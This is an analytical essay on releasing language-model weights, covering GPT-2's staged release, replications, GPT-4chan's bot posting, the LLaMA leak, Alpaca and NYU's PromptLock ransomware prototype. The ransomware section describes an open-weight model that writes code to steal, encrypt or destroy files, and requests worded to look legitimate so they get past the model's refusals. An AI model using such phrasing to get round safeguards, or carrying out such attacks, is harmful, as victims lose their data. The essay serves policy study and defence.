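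In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that training the full model in a month would take 80 graphics processors, which cost about $50,000 to rent. He doubled this to allow for trial and error. If training cost about $100,000, withholding the model would keep it from small organisations but not from a foreign government trying to swing an election. Howard thought that defenders would need the same tools to identify such a campaign and push back. But he also expected replication to take at least a couple of months, and he compared releasing the model without warning to publishing a software flaw before anyone can fix it. He remained undecided about whether the model should be released.

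The three essayists agreed more than the titles of their essays suggest. Zelikman conceded that the governments and large companies with most to gain could build their own version, and expected a copy to appear online within months. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise if OpenAI committed to a date. None of them argued that withholding GPT-2 would stop the most capable attackers. They disagreed about whether the benefit of delaying everyone else by a few months would outweigh the harm to researchers and defenders. Zelikman thought it would, because lawmakers could use the time and developers needed to practice making such decisions with a model whose release would not be a catastrophe.

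### Three tiers of malicious actor

OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. In its final report, Solaiman and colleagues describe the lowest tier as low-skilled actors with few resources, who may be ideologically motivated or simply curious. The middle tier is moderately skilled programmers who can build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The highest tier is advanced persistent threats, such as state-sponsored groups with long-term aims. Actors in any tier may want money, political influence or chaos.

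Low-skilled actors mostly misuse what others have built. In 2016, for example, Twitter users fed offensive phrases to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, until it repeated them. Such actors could not have corrupted GPT-2 this way, because it did not learn from its users, but they could give it malicious prompts. OpenAI monitored this group by reading public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. After the February announcement, it found people discussing misuse, and it attributed this to press coverage. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. A few announced plans to misuse the model, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had the skill or resources to carry them out.

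Moderately skilled programmers soon connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord and shared their code openly. Their bots had harmless uses, but malicious groups also organise on those sites. OpenAI judged the immediate risk minimal because building such a bot into a working malicious system takes time. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which can be profitable even when very few recipients respond, but it had found no code or documentation for doing so. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from the model without a person checking them.

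OpenAI did not try to monitor advanced persistent threats closely, because it wrote that it could not devote significant resources to them and that governments and specialist firms were better equipped to do so. Solaiman and colleagues make one concrete observation that may concern this tier, which is that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They do not name the governments or describe the experiments.

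Delaying release affects only people who would otherwise download the model, and a well-funded group can train its own. Solaiman and colleagues therefore concluded that staged release would "primarily affect the low and middle ends of the actor distribution". It probably affected the middle most directly. Low-skilled people can do little with model weights until somebody builds an easy interface, as others had already done for face-swapping and for flooding websites with traffic. Withholding the weights delays the programmers who could build that interface, and less skilled people have to wait for them. OpenAI expected better tools to lower the skill required over time, so the protection would not last.

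### What OpenAI's partners measured

Four university groups studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University examined how credible people found GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute examined the model's use by extremists. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked after GPT-2 was fine-tuned. Some partners received the model itself, while others received only a secure way to generate text with it. OpenAI's standard agreement limited partners to an approved project and required an update every four weeks. Partners had to submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds.

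Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch first tested hand-picked stories. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article, had each write 20 continuations and chose the three or four most readable. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers considered stories by the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. Stories by the 774-million and 1.5-billion models scored around 75%, statistically similar to real New York Times articles, and one story by the 774-million model scored higher than the real article. The test fairly represents a propagandist who edits the model's output. It is weaker evidence about automated campaigns, because the selection hides the bad stories and may also hide differences between the models.

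For the follow-up, completed in October 2019, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text, and nobody selected the best results. For each model, 200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. If the conversion was linear, the full model averaged almost 3 out of 4 on each question and the 355-million model about 2.7.

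The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though both did significantly better than the 355-million-parameter model. Kreps and McCain argued that the full model's best stories were still better. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model, but chance could easily produce that difference.

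Many readers also wrote that they could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine might have written it (the question didn't ask about authorship). People who noticed errors or missing sources often still rated a story as credible because the events seemed plausible. One reader judged a story by what Donald Trump, then the US president, might allow to happen. This suggests that an attacker gains more from matching readers' expectations than from being accurate. But every story in the automated test concerned the same event, and the readers were better educated and more Democratic than Americans as a whole.

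In its November announcement, OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because its output was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model. This argument from marginal risk is reasonable for news stories, since attackers could already download a model that did nearly as well. But OpenAI had set that baseline itself by publishing the smaller model in August. Staged release can lead a developer to release its largest model through a series of small increases, each of which looks harmless compared with the last. The survey also could not show whether the full model was better at other tasks, such as imitating an ideology after fine-tuning.

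Middlebury's researchers reasoned that extremists may care less about producing fake news than about flooding online discussions with comments, where taking the right ideological line matters more than accuracy. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each of four collections of manifestos, speeches and political writings, representing white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. Each copy then wrote about 50 passages from the same neutral opening. The researchers compared the most distinctive words in each set and used software to sort the passages by topic.

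The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and their passages formed clear ideological clusters. They did not always keep to an argument. The white-supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines, possibly because one of the manifestos sets out such arguments in order to rebut them. The researchers acknowledged that word counts and clusters were only proxies for ideology, and they had not yet asked experts or ordinary readers to judge the passages. OpenAI summarised the work as showing that extremist groups can use GPT-2 for misuse, but a small academic team had only produced text that resembled extremist propaganda. The team had not tested whether the text would persuade or recruit anybody, or looked for groups that wanted such a tool. The experiments with Grover had also shown that detectors could not reliably catch such text.

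### Students rebuild the model

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's secrecy was part of the attraction, he said, because "It was much cooler to do something scary." He told Shevlane that the work took about 200 hours, that he had never used this type of model before, and that OpenAI's published code supplied about 80% of what he needed. Google lent him computing time that he valued at around $43,000.

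Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, called Leahy and described how disinformation campaigns might use GPT-2. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still meant to publish. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. But the researcher worried that developers of much more powerful systems would one day need time to check them, and thought the field should get used to giving them that time. Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that norm, so he kept the model private.

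Leahy's copy of GPT-2 turned out to be poor. In his *Addendum* (2019), its perplexity on LAMBADA is 109.5, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 (lower is better). His early measurements had misled him because he had let his training and test data mix. He doubted that the model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, though he thought it might save someone effort in training a better one. His decision not to release it therefore prevented little direct misuse. His experience counts against the claim that anyone with the paper and enough hardware could reproduce GPT-2 at the first attempt.

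Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated the full GPT-2 in August and published their weights. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. Their model's perplexity was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's and better than that of the 774-million-parameter model. Cohen, quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, said that publication would let researchers "help secure against future potential abuses". The magazine put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which fits Shevlane's account that Google lent the students about $500,000 worth of computing for ten models. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000.

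Both replications ran on computing power lent by Google, so they do not show that any attacker could have done the same. But Google was not selecting for trustworthiness. It gave Leahy his first access before he had said what he was working on, and Gokaslan believed that the company wanted to advertise its chips. If an undergraduate could get the hardware this way, a moderately skilled attacker with a plausible story perhaps could too.

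OpenAI's tight control over access was also one reason researchers built rival models. The Brown students first wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it from OpenAI. Rowan Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered the Grover team only a demonstration of one of the middle-sized models, without the weights or any control over word selection, so the team built its own generator.

Companies mostly cooperated with OpenAI. Hugging Face, which then made chatbots, and the Israeli firm AI21 held back larger models until OpenAI published its own, although AI21 thought the danger exaggerated. The chipmaker Nvidia published code for training a model with 8.3 billion weights but withheld the weights themselves. According to Shevlane's source at OpenAI, Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Shevlane suggests that companies found holding back models easier than universities did because companies can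 order their researchers not to publish, and employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about the consequences of publishing. The software company Salesforce was an exception. In September it released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights that gave users more control over style and content than GPT-2 did. Its researchers had consulted the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, but not OpenAI's policy team.

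Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed the public availability of a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, so the delay was partly symbolic. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete test of the process. Training has since become much cheaper. By May 2024 a programmer could train an equivalent of the smallest GPT-2, the only size OpenAI never withheld, in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

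### What nine months of monitoring could show

When it published the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. How reassuring this is depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Let p be the probability, before any monitoring, that a group was misusing GPT-2, and d the probability that monitoring would detect that misuse. If monitoring never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the probability of misuse falls from p to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

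Suppose p is 20%. For amateurs who boast on public forums, d might be 80%, and finding nothing would lower the probability of misuse to about 5%. For a state agency that never discusses its work in public, d might be 5%, and the probability would fall only to 19%. These numbers are invented, but they show why finding nothing is good evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about a state agency. Solaiman and colleagues likewise concluded that lower-tier threats were less immediate than they had thought, but said their findings did not rule out work by criminal groups or states.

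Even for the lower tiers, OpenAI was observing only what people did with the smaller models. Nobody could download anything close to the full GPT-2 until August, and the months from August to November were a short time to build and deploy a malicious system. The monitoring also could not show whether staged release had prevented misuse or nobody had found GPT-2 worth misusing, since the forums would have been quiet in either case. Publicity further complicated the evidence, because OpenAI believed that coverage of its own warning had prompted much of the talk it found.

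The partners' studies revealed more about what GPT-2 could do than the monitoring revealed about what people wanted to do with it. They showed that GPT-2 could write news stories many readers accepted and could imitate extremist writing, the abilities OpenAI had worried about in February. Nobody had comparable evidence on whether attackers would find GPT-2 cheaper or more useful than human writers. According to Shevlane, a member of OpenAI's policy team warned a colleague in April 2019 that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions.

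Looking back on the decision in 2024, Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, compared predicting harm to financial trading, where someone may be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). If the harm OpenAI foresaw was years away and depended on stronger models, holding back GPT-2 for nine months could not have prevented much of it.

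## GPT-J and Alpaca, 2021 to 2023: releasing what others could build

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It kept the weights private and sold access through an API. That July, volunteers, mostly software engineers and hobbyists, founded EleutherAI to build a copy that anyone could use and examine (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*). Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had kept his own copy of GPT-2 private in 2019. EleutherAI released GPT-J, with six billion weights, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in 2022. Each was the largest English model of its type that the public could download at the time.

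### EleutherAI's reasons

EleutherAI explained its policy in a blog post that began with safety research. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and some abilities worth studying, such as picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, appear only in large models. EleutherAI wanted people without a big laboratory's budget to do this work before models became truly dangerous. It was confident that models of GPT-3's size were not yet that dangerous, because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed.

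EleutherAI also thought it was too late for secrecy. It attributed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release to the paper, which had shown that a simple design keeps improving as developers spend more on it. "The only secret was that it was possible," EleutherAI wrote. It argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. It also named six large models that well-funded developers had already built.

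EleutherAI expected the top 1% of dangerous actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them, since "Security through obscurity is not security". It saw language models as only the latest tool for misleading the public, after cheap troll farms and recommendation algorithms, and thought society needed to study the attacks and develop defences. It called language models a "Photoshop for text", much as Hugh Zhang had argued about GPT-2, and thought that companies offering access only through an API were putting on a show of security that required little sacrifice from them.

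EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the post gives no rule for sizes in between. The limit follows from the argument about GPT-3's record, since a model far larger than any in use has no record. But GPT-3's record comes from monitored access, so it is little evidence of what people would do if they had the weights. The catastrophe EleutherAI had in mind was also an AI seizing power, not a person using one for fraud.

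The claim about research has the best evidence. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists papers that earlier public releases had made possible, including work on how models memorise their training data and on reverse-engineering their inner workings. Outsiders could pay to use GPT-3 but could not see its training data. The paper is also more guarded than the blog post. It says the case for release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances", including that the most aggressive laboratories already had stronger models and would gain little from this one.

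### How long it took to copy GPT-3

The early attempts to match GPT-3 suggest that few groups could build such a model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from late 2022, found that DeepMind had a better model seven months after GPT-3 was published. But 23 months passed before anyone shared the weights of a model as good as GPT-3. That model was Meta's OPT-175B, and researchers had to apply for access. The study counts EleutherAI's attempt as unsuccessful because GPT-NeoX reached only about a ninth of GPT-3's size. It reports 85% confidence that only AI companies with more than $10 million, or partners of such companies, had built models of this class in the two years after GPT-3's publication.

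The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was computing power, followed by skilled staff. By the study's estimates, OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial and error, and Meta spent about $6 million on its copy two years later. EleutherAI was partly right about the secret, because publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up rivals' work more than donated computing or free software did. But the publicity mainly helped organisations that already had money and engineers.

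Running a finished model costs far less than training one. Rethink Priorities estimated that one day's use of BLOOM, an open-weight model about as large as GPT-3, would produce 150 million English words for $240 in computing, after a very good computer science graduate had spent up to three months setting it up. It thought hundreds to thousands of people could do something like this by 2022. Someone with $240 but not $6 million gained almost nothing from the GPT-3 paper and a great deal from the public release of weights, so EleutherAI's 99% figure, which it did not support with any measurement, cannot be right for everyone.

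### Who gains from a release

*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, had already answered the argument based on what the strongest actors can do. They wrote that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers together "rather than cherry-picking the most capable actors". A publication most helps wrongdoers in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

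A release makes the difference to an attacker with probability a × (1 − c), where a is the chance that the attacker can make use of it and c is the chance that the attacker would have got the same thing without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a is 95% and c is 90% for a state agency, 70% and 5% for a competent programmer, and 5% and 0% for an amateur. The release then makes the difference about 10% of the time for the agency, 67% for the programmer and 5% for the amateur. So even if a state can train its own model, we can't conclude that the release makes little difference to the programmer.

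The zone also depends on what the developer publishes. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a new scientific insight helps people who were nearly skilled enough to reach it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and weights help people who cannot afford to train the model. EleutherAI's post does not distinguish between these when it treats the GPT-3 paper as having done nearly all the harm that a public copy of the model could do.

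Suppose that harm is heavy-tailed, with 1% of dangerous actors causing 99% of the damage. If everyone in that 1% can train their own model, withholding one prevents at most 1% of the harm. But the most harmful actors aren't necessarily the best equipped, since harm depends on intent as well as skill. If groups that rely on other people's weights caused a third of the harm, withholding the weights could prevent up to a third. Black and colleagues write that companies and governments able to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than "a random individual". This is plausible, but a random individual mostly doesn't want to do harm, and the worry is about the few who do.

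Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. A team that reasons this way may well be right, because its rivals are reasoning the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

### Why there is no patch for trust

The slogan against security through obscurity comes from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that other fields may have no fix that is as cheap and complete. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible.

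Attackers who use language models exploit habits that are harder to replace than locks. In one case criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody wants to give up. Warning the public about machine-written text reduces trust in genuine writing, a harm Eric Zelikman had named.

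Detection is a limited defense. An attacker can run generated articles through a published detector and discard the ones it catches. The Grover team found that the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to train on. Detecting faked voices might require monitoring everyone's calls. Publication also helps defenders such as Facebook less than it otherwise would, because they have their own AI researchers and could often have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

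They deliberately considered only security. Publication also advances science and lets outsiders check what laboratories are doing, and they accept that these benefits may outweigh the harm. Someone who agrees with them about misuse can therefore still favour releasing GPT-J for the research it allowed, but cannot also accept EleutherAI's stronger claim that withholding a model achieves practically nothing.

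### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about a model fine-tuned from GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board, an anonymous forum full of racist and other hateful messages. Andrey Kurenkov gives the fullest account in The Gradient (2022). Kilcher's bots posed as people and posted 15,000 messages on the board in 24 hours, more than 10% of everything posted there that day according to The Next Web. They had posted more than 30,000 by the time he stopped them. Users realized a bot was involved because it was posting everywhere, but they did not mention language models. That is a problem for the Photoshop analogy, which depends on people knowing what the technology can do.

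Kilcher also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The upload included code for running the model on a server but not the code for the bots. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer wrote that they could understand training and testing such a model but not letting it post 30,000 unfiltered messages. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, also objected to the open download. Oakden-Rayner wanted people to register, describe their project and sign an agreement before getting harmful models, as medical researchers must do to get sensitive data.

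Kilcher asked for one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" did not. This is the argument from marginal risk, and it is a fair question. Kurenkov answered that the download saves work for someone who can program but knows little about AI, which puts that person in the Goldilocks zone. Kilcher could include GPT-J in this comparison only because EleutherAI had published it a year earlier. Kilcher also said that bots and foul language were normal on the board, while Kurenkov thought the posts' effect on its users might be small but was not negligible, though neither had measured it.

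Kilcher's main scientific claim was weak. It rested on GPT-4chan scoring slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov noted that on the multiple-choice version, all the models tested, including GPT-4chan, did worse than random guessing. Fine-tuning may have made the model forget some misconceptions and guess more, and fine-tuning it on random characters might have raised the score further. A generator of hateful text can help train detectors of it, but Kurenkov cited four earlier projects that had done this without releasing their generators.

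Hugging Face's chief executive called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". After much internal debate, the company at first left the model up, provided its page carried clear warnings, and turned off its online demo. It then rushed out a feature for restricting who could download a model, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, when the restriction feature was not ready, and an employee later said the company should probably have asked for a delay.

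Stanford researchers had called for community norms on releasing models in May. On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a public statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, which hundreds of researchers and developers signed. Liang and Reich acknowledged that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech. Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but he thought a mass letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*).

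### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explains that smaller, better models would let people without large computing resources study such models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, which was published three years earlier, on most tests and ran on a single graphics processor.

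Meta's restriction of LLaMA to vetted users lasted only days before someone posted a download link on 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model to become public so far. EleutherAI had predicted that rivals with enough money and skill would copy such models. LLaMA spread without being rebuilt, because one person who had received or stolen it shared it.

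The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients leaks a model with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, that chance is 26% with 30 teams, roughly the number that received the largest Grover, and 95% with 300. Careful vetting lowers q, but a developer who wants to serve the whole research community has to keep adding recipients.

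Programmers then removed most of the remaining difficulty of running LLaMA. Willison describes three days of this work in March in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. One person ran a compressed copy of the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, at ten seconds per word fragment. Another published a tool that installed LLaMA with a single command, and a third got it working on a phone. In 2019 OpenAI had expected tools like these to lower the skill required.

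In June 2023 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta about the leak (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They called the protections "seemingly minimal" and said that Meta should have known the model would spread. As an example, they reported that ChatGPT refused to write a message in which a stranger pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They accepted that open models can help outsiders find and fix weaknesses. Their questions included how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered an API or a closed testing environment, either of which would have kept the weights under Meta's control.

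### Alpaca

On 13 March 2023, about ten days after the leak, a Stanford team that included Percy Liang announced a model built on the smallest LLaMA. LLaMA had learned only to continue text, and the team wanted it to follow instructions as ChatGPT does. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe giving text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, 175 human-written instructions with answers as examples and having it produce 52,000 more, for under $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on the results, which took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100.

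Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each. Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89, a remarkable result for $600. With 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The prompts covered everyday tasks such as writing emails. The team reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003.

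The price covers only a small part of the work behind Alpaca. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 2,048 processors for about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. If processor time scales with the number of weights and the amount of training text, the smallest LLaMA took around 75,000 processor-hours, while Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24. Taori and colleagues could build their model cheaply because Meta had supplied the weights and OpenAI had sold them the examples. Alpaca partly supports EleutherAI's belief that companies cannot keep such abilities to themselves, since OpenAI never released text-davinci-003's weights and Taori and colleagues still copied much of its behaviour through the API. But without LLaMA they would have had to start from a weaker public model or find much more money.

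Taori and colleagues published the recipe for reasons similar to Rowan Zellers's for publishing Grover. Academics needed a model to study falsehoods, stereotypes and toxic text, and had none close in quality to the commercial ones. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the recipe would show "bad actors" what was feasible and help them build harmful models. They hoped the same knowledge would prompt quick work on defences, and judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk.

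The Alpaca team argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add little risk, because the recipe was so simple. Like OpenAI with the middle-sized GPT-2, the team was measuring added risk against a baseline it had set itself, in this case by publishing the recipe. The argument also overlooks people who could use a finished model but could not carry out the recipe. The team published the data and code at once and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. It allowed only academic use, because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build competing models, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures.

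The public could also try Alpaca on a web page, which had an OpenAI filter for harmful content and a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets others recognise the output. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the team took the page down on 21 March, citing "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". AI Business' *That Was Fast* confirmed the reasons with the researchers and noted that the data and code were still available. The web page was the only version of Alpaca that had a filter and a watermark and that the team could shut down. Anyone following the recipe on their own computer had none of these safeguards. Taori and colleagues had recognised this when they added them, and had hoped mainly to set an example for other developers.

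Meta told reporters after the leak that it would keep sharing its research, according to Fortune (2023). In July it dropped the vetting and offered its next generation of models to researchers and businesses. *Llama 2* (2023) gives reasons similar to EleutherAI's, arguing that openness spreads expertise and lets academics, civil society and industry work together to expose the risks and develop solutions. The licence comes with a policy against unlawful use, but Meta cannot see how people use copies on their own machines.

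## Ransomware 3.0, 2025: a university prototype taken for criminal malware

In the summer of 2025, a team at New York University (NYU) played the part of a criminal by building prototype ransomware, malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Programmers normally write ransomware's code in advance, but the NYU prototype carried instructions in plain English, sent them to an open-weight language model, and ran the code the model returned. Before the team had presented its work, a security company found a copy and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware.

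### From upload to correction

The team began work in late July and finished its evaluation by the end of August, according to Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student newspaper. During final testing, it uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the team did not clearly mark the upload as academic work. Security companies search VirusTotal for new threats, and Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the security firm ESET, reviewed new uploads there every day.

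ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), an alert issued by Thailand's national response team on 28 August, dates Cherepanov's discovery to 25 August. ESET announced it a day or two later and named the program PromptLock. NYU published its own announcement on 28 August. ESET added a note about the NYU study to its page on 3 September, after the study's authors had contacted the company. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from the university's engineering school, ESET learned that the program was NYU's two days after its announcement, which would be several days before it added the note.

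ESET had been more careful than many of the headlines. In its first announcement, ESET (2025) wrote that nobody had seen PromptLock in an actual attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. But it also said it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, and after the correction it maintained that its findings "remain valid". That is defensible as a description of the code, but the discovery was much less newsworthy once it no longer suggested that any criminal was working on such a program.

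Md Raz, a doctoral student and the study's lead author, told iTnews that the episode showed such systems are "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". The experts were right, however, that the code was meant to steal and encrypt files. They didn't know who had written it, but that is no evidence that the attack would work on a real victim. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classes the prototype as a hazard because it had caused no harm.

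### The attacker in the threat model

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) expected three kinds of attackers to want such a tool. Individuals and small groups could use it to make up for a lack of skill, criminal gangs could use it to attack more victims with fewer staff, and state-aligned groups might want it for sabotage. These categories resemble the tiers OpenAI had drawn up for GPT-2, but the NYU team did not look for real members of any tier.

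The program attacks in four phases. It surveys the machine, picks out valuable files, then steals, encrypts or destroys them, and finally writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. A person starts the program but takes no further part.

The threat model assumes that the attacker has already broken in and that the victim's machine can reach a language model over the network. It leaves out gaining extra privileges, spreading to other machines and evading security software. The prototype had no way to remain on a machine long term (known as persistence), and the team did not study how an attacker would negotiate or collect a ransom. Much of what makes ransomware difficult for criminals comes before or after the part the team automated, but NYU's announcement was headed "large language models can execute complete ransomware attacks autonomously".

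The team used gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, open-weight models that OpenAI had released that August after testing how attackers might misuse them. Raz and colleagues avoided commercial services because providers block such requests and suspend the accounts behind them, and because an attacker who downloads a model doesn't depend on any provider. Both reasons support the distinction between monitored access and open weights, since monitored access would probably have hindered the attacker in this experiment.

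### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested the prototype on a Windows PC, a company server and a Raspberry Pi standing in for an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files for each machine and hid ten sensitive files in every set. The models almost always chose the action that the team thought suited the machine.

| Machine | Action | Sensitive files found, smaller / larger model | Runs in which the action worked, smaller / larger model |
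|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Theft | 78% / 83% | 50% / 70% |
| Company server | Encryption | 72% / 78% | 80% / 90% |
| Industrial controller | Destruction | 38% / 48% | 90% / 100% |

The models did worst at finding sensitive files on the controller. Raz and colleagues suggest that private information is easy to recognise on a computer or a server, whereas a controller's most important files may be dull configuration settings.

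Washington Square News and iTnews reported that the models identified between 63% and 96% of sensitive files. That range seems to combine two measurements. On average, the smaller model identified 63% of sensitive files and the larger one 69%. The 96% is how often the larger model's chosen action worked on the files it had identified. Multiplying the identification and success rates for each machine suggests that the larger model's attacks affected about two-thirds of the sensitive files, and the smaller model's a little over half.

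Some of the success rates are hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, a run passes the identification step only if the model finds all ten sensitive files. The larger model passes every run on the controller, yet it finds only 48% of the files there on average, so the team must have applied a looser test. With only ten runs per machine, a program that succeeds every time could also still have a true success rate of about 74%.

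The larger model often refused to help open sensitive files and display their contents. It completed this step in only 10 to 40% of runs, depending on the machine, compared with 90 to 100% for the smaller model. But in the one run that the paper describes in detail, the program still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files after the larger model refused this step, though it could not personalise the ransom note. The ethics statement says the team never tried to bypass the models' safeguards. That is true in the narrow sense that the team used no known jailbreak, but it did word its requests to look legitimate.

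The smaller model had a different weakness, which was that it made errors in the encryption code. In eight runs its encryption appeared to work, but only one followed the intended method correctly. The attacker could usually adjust the decryption program to compensate, but in rare cases the errors made the encryption weak or the files impossible to recover. The larger model made no such mistakes. The samples that ESET found used the smaller model.

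### Cheap to run is not the same as profitable

Each attack used about 23,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would cost $0.70 on a commercial service, according to the paper. Raz and colleagues argue that such low costs would let criminals target small victims who were not previously worth attacking. Whether criminals would do so depends on more than the price of running a model. An extortionist's expected profit from a victim is roughly q × R − A − c, where R is the ransom, q the chance that the victim pays it, A the cost of breaking in and collecting the money, and c the cost of the attack in between. The experiments measured part of c. They left out A by assumption and could not provide an estimate of q because they had no victims. q will fall if people learn that the files can't be recovered.

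The prototype therefore showed that, in a laboratory, freely available models could plan and carry out the middle stages of a ransomware attack. It gave no evidence that criminals would prefer this design to the ransomware they already rent from one another.

### Warning, detection and accidental release

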